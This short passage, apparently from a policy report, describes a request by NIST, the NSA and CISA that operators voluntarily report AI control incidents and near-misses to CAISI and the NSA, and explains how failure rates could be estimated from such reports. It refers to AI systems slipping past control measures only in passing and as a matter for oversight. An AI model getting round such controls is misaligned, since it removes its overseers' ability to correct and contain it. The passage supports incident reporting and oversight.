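NIST, the NSA and CISA have asked operators to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, and to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Reporting is voluntary, but researchers could estimate a rate from the reports if operators also stated how many tests they had run and how they had searched for failures, and if CAISI were free to publish the totals.
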